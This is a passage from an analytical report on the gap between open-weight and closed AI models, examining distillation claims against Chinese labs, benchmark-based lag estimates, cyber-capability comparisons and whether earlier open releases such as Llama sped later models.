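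The strongest accusation came in September from the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they named six companies and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. China's foreign ministry told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the reporter.

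The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the strategy. Some of their details are also inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1. DeepSeek updated R1 and V3 after their first releases, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period the agencies give.

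The agencies also state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot replied that the two releases were only 37 days apart, which was too little time to train such a model. That is a good argument against the idea that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable 5, but it doesn't exclude a late round of fine-tuning on Fable 5's outputs. Lambert thinks the timing makes any effect on K3 unlikely.

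### How much of the catching up comes from distillation

Dario Amodei makes a more limited claim than the agencies. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, he wrote that distillation uses computing much more efficiently than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese companies build better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow. In his view, distillation cannot make them equal to the American companies, but it can bring China's frontier to "within a few months" of the American one. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it sells closed models and campaigns for tighter chip controls. The claim also omits the most important number here, how far behind China would be without distillation. Distillation explains most of the catching up if that gap would be a year or two, but little if it would be only a month or two longer than the present one.

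How much a student model improves depends on more than the volume of text it learns from. Lambert estimates that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, nearly all from MiniMax and Moonshot. That is at least 35 times the size of the set used to train R1's students, and Lambert thinks it could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's share was too small to matter much. But a large collection of good text can make a student worse if it doesn't suit the rest of the student's training, and the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

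*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, comes closest to measuring how much computing distillation saves. It estimates that models trained on R1's outputs needed several times less computing to reach their scores on GPQA Diamond, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Epoch AI suspects that savings as large as those on MATH are specific to a few benchmarks. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only part of its recipe. Based on such evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing needed for broad abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so distillation would close a good part of that gap but not all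 of it.

Epoch AI describes R1's students as trained on the teacher's probabilities, but the R1 paper describes training on text alone. Training on text makes the result more relevant to closed models, because an interface that showed the model's reasoning could have supplied the same kind of data.

Some researchers think the effect is much smaller. One is Beren (2026), a researcher at Zyphra, an American company that also distils other models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that distilled text mostly helps a model get started, and that reinforcement learning then produces the large gains. In that stage the model learns from its own attempts, so another model's text is no use. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. But a developer can reach that point without a teacher by sampling many attempts and training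 on the successful ones, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any examples of reasoning from a teacher. The usual bottleneck is building good environments and reliable ways to score attempts. Beren expects that losing access to American models would not massively hamper the Chinese companies.

This argument is convincing about copying a teacher's answers but less so about other uses of a teacher. Distillers also had Claude write tasks and grade attempts, and this work is close to the bottleneck Beren describes. Lambert replies that Claude graded very few samples, and that grading with the strongest models would be too expensive at scale. Lambert still sees a real benefit from distillation when a company enters a field where it has no good data, but expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning contributes more of a model's final ability.

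*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues the other way. Well-funded companies in a very competitive market are putting serious effort into these campaigns, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" if the campaigns were not worthwhile. They probably are, but distillation is cheap enough that it could be worth the money and still account for only a small part of the progress. Nobody has measured its contribution directly because, as the paper explains, someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said in 2026 that he had seen no good estimate of distillation's share.

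Cutting off Chinese companies' access to closed models would only partly test how much they gain from distilling them, since they could still learn from each other's open models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax, because the large technology companies have plenty of data from their own products. Chinese companies might also obtain American methods and data through hacking or insiders, two routes that Toner (2026) listed in Senate testimony in April.

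### What this does to the loop

If Amodei is right, some of the catching up that seems to result from earlier open releases actually results from Anthropic and OpenAI selling access to their closed models. A company that keeps its weights private but serves millions of customers still publishes its model's outputs, and competitors can begin learning from them on the day of launch. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies could prevent this by limiting their best models to internal use or selected customers. That would cost them much more than withholding weights, because they would give up most of their revenue.

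But the two channels also work in sequence. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can distil that developer's model freely. Sequoia Capital traces the route further, from American closed models to Chinese open weights and then to American companies that use those weights legally. Once a developer has published a model distilled from a closed one, others can use it without the resellers, false accounts and way around hidden reasoning that the first developer needed.

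Distillation from closed models therefore shortens the replication lag, but it doesn't by itself end the availability lag, because a rival that builds an equivalent model must still decide whether to publish it. To the extent that rivals catch up through distillation, the futility argument's premise that they will soon build an equivalent depends a good deal on developers deploying closed models.

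## What the measured lag between closed and open models shows

If released weights and distilled outputs help other developers catch up, open-weight models should trail closed ones by less than they otherwise would. Several groups have measured this gap, but their figures are estimates of the availability lag and provide little information about the replication lag.

### Computing a lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different dates on one scale. The lag for each open-weight model is the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public.

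Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1, so the lag was 64 days. By December 3 no open-weight model had scored higher, and the same calculation gave 93 days, although neither model had changed. In symbols, the lag on day *t* is:

lag(*t*) = *t* − *T*(*s*(*t*))

Here *s*(*t*) is the best score of any open-weight model published by day *t*, and *T*(*s*) is the first day on which a closed model scored *s* or more. Until someone publishes a better open model, *T*(*s*(*t*)) stays fixed and the lag grows by a day each day. A better open model shortens the lag, so the lag is usually at a low point on release days, and an average over all days will be higher.

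The formula also reflects a jump at the frontier only later, when open developers either match it or fail to. By December 3 the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368, but its arrival had no effect on the measured lag.

Raschka gives release-day lags for four other models. The last column below shows the closed model released on the day each lag began.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag on that day | Closed model |
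|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 23, 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 27, 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 4, 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 1, 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

Ergo does not belong in this series because, although it was the best American open-weight model, the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been available to download for four weeks. Without Ergo, the lags are 71, 130, 95 and 64 days, which are too few and too uneven to show a trend.

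The lag is longer for people with ordinary hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from up to a year earlier.

### Why the measures disagree

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It put the average at four months for January to May 2026.

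Scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI treats an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored 125 against GPT-4's 126, and Epoch AI counted it as having caught up after about 14 months. In the 2026 analysis, Epoch AI re-estimated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of them. This rule shortens the measured lag. The average lag was four months, but it would have been six if Epoch AI had required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's.

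The same release can have two very different lags, depending on how near-ties are treated. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind. Epoch AI rated it on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, so on that index there was no gap from its release until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

The rise in the measured lag from three months to four is weak evidence that open models fell further behind. The newer figure is well inside the older confidence interval, and Epoch AI changed its method from averaging over capability levels in 2025 to averaging over days in 2026.

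The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the time from when a closed model first passed a threshold, such as 40% or 45%, to when an open-weight model passed the same one. The recent lag was 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

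The difference likely arises because developers of open models train more heavily towards public tests, as Epoch AI also suspects. Part of it may be an artefact of testing, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can lower the scores.

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), avoided that problem by running Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and still found a large difference. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of problems from real software projects, and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found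 that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Training aimed at public tests may not explain all of the wider gap on PortBench, which may just be a harder test. Strong models score closer together on easy tests. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, which shows very little about how far apart they are.

Across all its tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, to be similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In May, CAISI (2026) had put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

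Any benchmark can also miss what users care about. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their chosen tests, but that their firm, SemiAnalysis, still prefers Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute the mismatch partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the benchmarks. A user who judged by daily work would probably estimate a longer lag than any of the figures from public tests.

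### The narrower lag in cybersecurity

The best evidence of a shrinking lag comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity. The two models AISI tested for its July 2026 analysis, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, trailed by 4 to 7 months.

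The range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as reverse engineering, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network attack it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such tests, but the results suggest that open models trail by more on long tasks.

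The comparison also ends just before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest gains in cyber capability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI warned that its figures do not predict how soon open models will match those gains. A test of Kimi K3 that July suggested that catching up might take a while. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 exploit-development tasks, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so in about 20.

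Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 the next month. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared it with Mythos Preview, which their employer, Anthropic, had announced five months before they wrote. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, rated GLM-5.3 level with the top closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, describe these as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". If they are counting back from October, the lag was at least a month shorter when Z.ai published the weights and grew afterward, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's did from 64 days to 93.

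A study by Lyptus Research, covered in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, found a similar lag of 5.7 months. Most 2026 estimates for cybersecurity are therefore between four and seven months. The lag has probably narrowed, but the size of the change is uncertain because only AISI has comparable figures for both years, its two ranges overlap, and the newer one depends on two models.

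### What the loop predicts

If the loop compounds, each release should shorten the next lag. Between 2024 and 2026, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai released many increasingly capable models, but the general lag did not clearly fall. Raschka's figures go up and down, Epoch AI's rose from three months to four, and the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag grew after DeepSeek released R1.

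Cloutier and colleagues disagree, arguing that a single trend line misleads because the gap moves in cycles. A leading company finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and copy it. Cloutier and colleagues therefore divide the history into eras, give each its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era. Open models took 8.5 months to catch up in the reasoning era, from o1-preview to an updated R1 in May 2025, and 4.8 months in the agent era, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6. The researchers also include an earlier era that began with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and conclude that the catch-up time halves with each new era.

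This result depends heavily on which models begin and end each era. On their tests, the original R1 scored 12 points below o1-preview, so they date the catch-up to the updated R1. On Raschka's index, the original R1 had already caught up after 130 days. In the latest era, GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, but open models took six months to pass it. If the original R1 ends its era and GPT-5.2 begins the latest one, the catch-up time rises from about four months to six. Three eras are also very few for inferring a regular halving.

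Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has different evidence for convergence. It uses data from the evaluation group METR, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind, but that the length of task they can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, describes the calculation as a simplified reproduction, and growth rates fitted to a few recent models can change quickly. Still, the forecast is clear and should be testable in 2027.

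### Two readings of a flat lag

One reading is that open releases don't help followers much. R1 is the strongest evidence for this. DeepSeek published its method as well as the weights, so R1 was the release most likely to shorten later lags. Yet the general lag afterwards was no shorter, and by some measures it was longer.

But releases can help a great deal without making the lag shrink over time. Suppose that every developer of open models saves three months by starting from the latest published work. The lag would then be three months shorter than it would be without releases, and it would stay that way for as long as the saving lasted. A flat lag is therefore evidence against help that grows with each release, but not against help that stays constant.

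The other reading is that the frontier was speeding up and releases kept open models from falling behind. There is good evidence for the speed-up. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier rose by 8 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or about one point a month. By November, less than seven months later, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), which is 16 points above GPT-5.5, a rise of more than two points a month. Epoch AI revises old scores as new results arrive, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large.

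If the lag stays flat while the closed frontier speeds up, open developers must have sped up too. Suppose the frontier gains one point a month and open models are four points behind, a lag of four months. The frontier then speeds up to two points a month. If open models keep gaining one point a month, after a year they are 16 points behind and the lag has doubled to eight months. To keep the lag at four months, they would have to be only eight points behind, which means gaining 20 points in the year instead of 12.

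It also means that the gap in ability grew. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every *D* months, a lag of *L* months means they can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as open models can. With Mozilla's figures, the ratio is 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. Lyptus Research found that the doubling time for cyber tasks was 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. At the slower pace, the 5.7-month lag it found would mean that closed models can handle tasks 1.5 times as long, and at the faster pace, twice as long. Someone worried about what criminals can do with open models may care mostly about the lag in months, while a company choosing between an open and a closed model may care more about the ratio.

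It is unclear why open developers sped up. More computing power alone probably does not explain it. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, where most of the leading open-weight models come from. Chinese developers may have made up for having less computing power by building on each other's releases. But distillation from closed models, published methods or more post-training would produce the same lag, so lag data alone do not show how much keeping up depended on released weights.

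The figures rule out the strongest version of the loop, in which each release sharply shortens the wait for the next. They are compatible with a version in which releases matter a lot but only hold the lag steady. The futility argument requires only that the lag be short, not that it shrink, and three to eight months may be short enough for a developer who doubts that much can happen in that time. Whether open releases help make the argument true depends on how long the lag would have been without them.

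It may take some time to tell from the late-2026 figures whether open models are keeping up with closed ones. Because the lag is measured retrospectively, the jump to Fable 5.2 has barely affected it so far. If open developers match that jump by the spring of 2027, they will have kept up even though closed models were improving much faster. The flat lags of 2024 to 2026 will look more like the slow start of a widening gap if matching it takes them a year.

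### Models that the lag does not count

Raschka counts only closed models that were available to the public, and Epoch AI counts only those with enough public benchmark results. Both note that companies may have better unreleased models. Cloutier and colleagues give two examples of the delay between training and release. GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training. They assume Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which would mean Anthropic waited 114 days before it released Fable 5. If Anthropic had Fable-level ability by mid-February, Ergo was 289 days behind when Amazon published it, rather than 175.

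Such delays make the true lag longer than the measured lag in every year, but they affect the trend only if they change. If the measured lag is flat, the true lag has narrowed somewhat if delays have become shorter, as these two cases would suggest, or widened if companies now hold back their strongest models for longer. Two cases are too few to show which has happened.

The lag also doesn't count equivalent models that developers could have published but did not. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models for years, but it offered Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only through an interface. Epoch AI scored Muse Spark at 155, level with Claude Opus 4.6 from two months earlier. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published later the same month, scored 152. These scores are uncertain enough that their order could be wrong. On the best estimates, though, Meta could have put open models about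 two months behind the frontier by publishing Muse Spark's weights, when the average lag by that rule was six months.

Shorter delays count too. For example, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

A single company's decision can greatly lengthen or shorten the measured lag. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro private, Ergo might have been the best open-weight model on December 3, and the lag that day could have been as long as 177 days instead of 93.

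## What would have spread without open releases

Measuring the effect of open releases on the lag requires a counterfactual, an estimate of how long the lag would have been without them if everything else had stayed the same. Suppose a developer publishes a model six months after a closed one reached the same score. If the developer would have needed ten months without earlier open releases, those releases shortened the lag by four months. If it would have needed six months anyway, they didn't change the lag, even if the developer used them heavily.

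The answer depends on what we imagine removing. If nobody had ever published weights, the public could have downloaded only leaked or stolen models, so open releases explain almost all public access, but only by definition. The loop involves a less obvious claim, that earlier releases make later ones happen sooner. Testing that claim means assuming the later developer still decides to publish, and removing only the earlier weights it could have used.

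Open releases can have a large effect together even if each one is easy to replace. If Meta had never published Llama, developers could have started from another open model and might have lost little, but they would have had no such alternative if nobody had published any models.

### Other routes that could produce the same lag

Besides distilling closed models, developers can catch up in several ways without using anyone else's weights. The simplest is to train a comparable model separately. A follower that starts when the leader announces a success and needs six months to finish will be six months behind each time. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* describes something like this after OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. It already had the engineers, data and computing power, and seems mainly to have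 lacked the insight that such models were so useful, which news of OpenAI's result was enough to supply.

In late 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball predicted in *On Civilizational Triumph* (Hyperdimensional) that the same would happen with OpenAI's o1. He thought o1 relied on a trick that took ingenuity to find but not a massive data centre, so others would find it too, and some might publish it before the end of the year. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025.

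AI capabilities also spread through published papers. The diffusion study estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling laws (the formulas that predict how models improve with size), it would have taken six months for anyone else to discover either GPT-3's capabilities or those laws, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. Ideas also spread from China to the United States. A former OpenAI employee applied the training setup from DeepSeek's V2 paper to his own models, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translated interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

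Cheaper computing can keep a lag constant even if followers learn nothing from the leader. Suppose the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of *f* each year, and a follower can spend only 1/*k* of what the leader spent. The follower's lag in years is then:

lag = ln *k* / ln *f*

By the diffusion study's estimates, the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, Meta's replication two years later. The cost fell sevenfold, or by a factor of about 2.65 a year, partly because Meta had much more efficient chips. At that pace, a follower with a third of the leader's budget would always be 13 or 14 months behind. Costs have kept falling. Willison (2024) links to a demonstration in which the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, took 90 minutes and about $20 to train from scratch.

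But cheaper computing alone can't easily explain the lags of 2025 and 2026. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget could stay within four months of the leader only if costs fell by a factor of 1,000 a year, and MiniMax and Z.ai together had less than a tenth of Anthropic's budget in 2025. A company's total spending is a crude substitute for the cost of one model, but the gap is so large that these followers almost certainly had some other kind of help.

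Some of the spread may come from people who change employers. Expertise was the second-biggest obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, after computing power. The diffusion study estimates that a developer with about $10 million for computing would have needed only four people with two years of relevant experience between them. A few departing employees could therefore bring a capability to a new company, with a lag while it raised money and trained a model. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and researchers who left Meta founded the French company Mistral. Yet DeepSeek seems to have managed without recruiting from abroad. Liang said nobody on the V2 team had returned to China from overseas.

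Leaks and theft can abruptly end an availability lag. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A public leak ends the lag for everyone, while a government that steals a model and keeps it secret ends the lag only for itself. The diffusion study found no sign that leaks or theft had mattered for models like GPT-3 by 2022.

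Followers also buy from the leaders' suppliers. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, explains that the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new training environments and datasets, and that follower companies, many of them Chinese, later buy them at a steep discount. If so, the followers' lag depends partly on when the suppliers cut their prices. Lambert thinks people who attribute Chinese progress mainly to distillation overlook these purchases.

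### From GPT-2 to LLaMA

The years before capable open models became common give some idea of how these routes work without them. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, explains that it withheld the larger versions because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abusive posts. The company published the rest in stages over nine months, ending with the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

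According to *Pretrained AI Models* (2019), a student with computing resources from Google reportedly reproduced GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model, but decided not to publish it, citing the same fears of misuse as OpenAI. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter version at Brown University and published the weights while OpenAI was still withholding the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, they argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being difficult to replicate.

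The largest model spread within months even though OpenAI had withheld it. But OpenAI had already published the smaller versions, which outsiders could study, so this is not a clean example of spread without open releases.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI offered it only through an interface. The first successful replication, OPT-175B, came 23 months later, and Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved. The diffusion study estimated a 90% chance that, as late as November 15, 2022, nobody could immediately download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. The availability lag was therefore at least two years, compared with nine months or less for GPT-2.

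OpenAI had withheld both models at first, so the difference probably came from how hard each was to copy. GPT-3 cost an estimated $49 million in computing alone, including failed runs and experiments. An independent research collective had tried and failed to replicate it.

Meta released LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, to researchers in February 2023. The weights soon leaked, so people Meta had not approved could use them too. Developers quickly adopted the series. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for requiring frontier companies to release small open models, counts more than ten community versions with over a million downloads each and more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies based on Llama derivatives.

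Comparing the periods before and after LLaMA suggests that open releases matter. The public waited more than two years for an equivalent of GPT-3, but most estimates for 2024 to 2026 put open models three to eight months behind closed ones. In between, developers gained a series of capable models, and many built on them.

However, other things changed at the same time. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, three months before LLaMA, and language models then drew much more money and attention. In the diffusion study, publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up the development of similar models more than any other optional factor did, and ChatGPT brought far more publicity than GPT-3 had. Computing had also become cheaper, and more people knew how to train large models. Any of these changes could have shortened the lag even if Meta had released nothing.

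The timing also counts against a very large immediate effect. Llama 2, which Meta published in mid-2023, scored 39.9 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues use for that period, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By their measure, open models did not close that gap until Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, well over a year after the original LLaMA. Meta trained that model itself at great expense, so outsiders building on its earlier weights contributed little to closing the gap.

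*Position* calls LLaMA's release a "natural experiment", but download counts have no comparison group, so they can't show what developers would have done without it. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economic study, tries to provide a comparison group. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares how much an outcome changed among people affected by an event with how much it changed among people affected less. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the event.

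This study measured activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Activity among researchers who worked on language models fell in the week of LLaMA's release, perhaps because they were trying out the new model. It then rose for several weeks before levelling off. The study suggests that an open release may start a snowball effect, in which more research leads to further advances, but says that its data and method do not support strong causal claims.

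One problem with the comparison is that the boom after ChatGPT affected language-model researchers much more than other people. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after Meta released LLaMA, so many of these researchers might have become more active even without LLaMA. The comparison removes trends that both groups share, but not a surge of interest in one group's field. More activity on GitHub also does not necessarily lead to a better model, let alone a better model sooner.

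### How quickly closed developers caught up

Developers that train their own models and keep them private provide a second comparison. If they catch up as fast as developers of open models, something other than building on published weights may explain the short lag.

The GPT-3 period is the most useful case here because almost nobody could download a comparable model. The diffusion study identified nine models similar to GPT-3 built before OPT-175B, none of which had widely accessible weights. Companies could evidently follow OpenAI without an open model of that size. But the study reports 85% confidence that in GPT-3's first two years, every publicly known developer of such a model was an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or a partnership that included one. Universities, very small companies and independent groups had not built one alone.

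Closed developers have caught up even faster since then. For example, GPT-5.2 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 within weeks, and Meta's Muse Spark was about two months behind the frontier. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) reports that in December 2025, closed models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI shared first place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Several Chinese open-weight models were tied with them. Elon Musk had founded xAI only in 2023.

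These recent cases are weaker evidence than they look. OpenAI and Google were leaders themselves, and all four companies had far more computing power than most developers of open models. They could also read DeepSeek's papers and study its weights, so their speed doesn't show how fast they would have moved without open releases. The developers of GPT-3's early rivals had less open work to use, but even they used open-source tools for training large models, which the diffusion study ranks third among the factors that sped them up.

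Together, the two periods suggest that rich developers would have caught up within months whether or not anyone published weights. Published weights probably made a bigger difference to smaller developers, who could not otherwise have trained a comparable model. This implies that publishing weights has a modest effect on how soon the next company reaches a capability and a larger effect on how many companies reach it. Having more companies reach it could still shorten the availability lag, since only one of them has to publish its weights.

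### Whether Chinese developers needed Llama

Most of the leading open-weight models since 2024 have come from China, so the loop would be in doubt if Chinese developers had never depended on earlier releases. A dozen technologists and researchers at Chinese companies told The New York Times that open technology was a key driver of the country's progress, according to The Decoder's *China's AI models soar with help from US open-source technology*. But Meinhardt and colleagues write that the Chinese laboratories that started from Llama soon stopped relying on American models.

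"Open-source technology" can mean more than Llama's weights, however. It also includes PyTorch, the software library that Meta created and developers everywhere use to train models. Chinese companies would still have had PyTorch if Meta had kept Llama private.

The best-documented dispute concerns Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI. In February 2024, The New York Times reported that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology by training Llama's system with new data. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, replied that the reporters had misunderstood an online discussion. A user had asked 01.AI to rename two components of Yi so that software written for Llama 2 would run it. The request showed that the two models shared a design, but not that 01.AI had started from Meta's weights.

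01.AI's technical report, *Yi* (2024), has evidence for both sides. The models' code is "based on LLaMA's implementation", but Meta had not published its training data or training code. 01.AI therefore had to write its own training code and train the models from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text that it had collected and filtered. EleutherAI adds that Meta had not invented the main features of Llama 2's design. For example, Llama 2 tracks word order with a method that researchers at a Chinese company had published in 2021, and it saves computation with a method from Google.

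EleutherAI is right that Yi was not a modified copy of Llama, but 01.AI may still have saved some work by using Llama's design. A published design that someone has already trained successfully at scale is more useful than a list of promising components. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) indicates how much work such a design can save. It reports that Tsinghua University and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, ran more than 30 failed trials before they found a design stable enough for their own large model. Datasets that trace which models derive from others would miss this kind of help. Longpre and colleagues, for instance, count a model as derived only if it inherits another's weights, not if it merely has the same architecture or code.

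GLM-130B is also the best evidence that Chinese developers would have built capable large models without open releases. Zeng and colleagues trained it on 96 machines with eight chips each between May 6 and July 3, 2022, finishing seven months before Meta released the first LLaMA weights. They aimed to publish a model at least as good as GPT-3, and theirs did better on many English tests. The company behind GLM-130B later built the GLM-5 series, so one of the main Chinese developers of open models could already train a large model before LLaMA.

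Zeng and colleagues still drew on other people's open work, including a large public collection of English text and a published method for keeping training stable. They finished GLM-130B more than two years after OpenAI published GPT-3. Chinese developers were able to follow without Llama, but GLM-130B is not evidence that they could have done so within six months.

DeepSeek had deliberately moved away from Llama's design by 2024. Liang's interviewer assumed that most Chinese companies copied Llama's architecture, and Liang said that doing so made sense for anyone who wanted to launch a product quickly. But DeepSeek wanted to build more capable models with limited resources, and Liang estimated that Llama's design was two generations behind the best in efficiency. DeepSeek's new form of attention needed only 5% to 13% of the memory that the usual method required. Liang thought that keeping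 a model closed gave only a temporary advantage, but also that "replication requires time and cost", and open releases could reduce both.

Some of the fiercest argument has been about a much less important model. In November 2024, The Japan Times carried a Reuters report that six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutions under the People's Liberation Army's main research body, had used an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a military tool meant to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. According to GZERO Media, Meta said that this broke its terms of use, but called one outdated model "irrelevant" to the global competition.

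Ball largely agrees with Meta. The researchers had fine-tuned the model on public information about military affairs and asked it fairly basic questions, such as what a particular American laboratory does. The Llama version they used ranked last, 155th, on Chatbot Arena, while the best Chinese model ranked sixth, ahead of Llama 3.1. Ball concludes that the Chinese military had perfectly good domestic models and probably preferred them.

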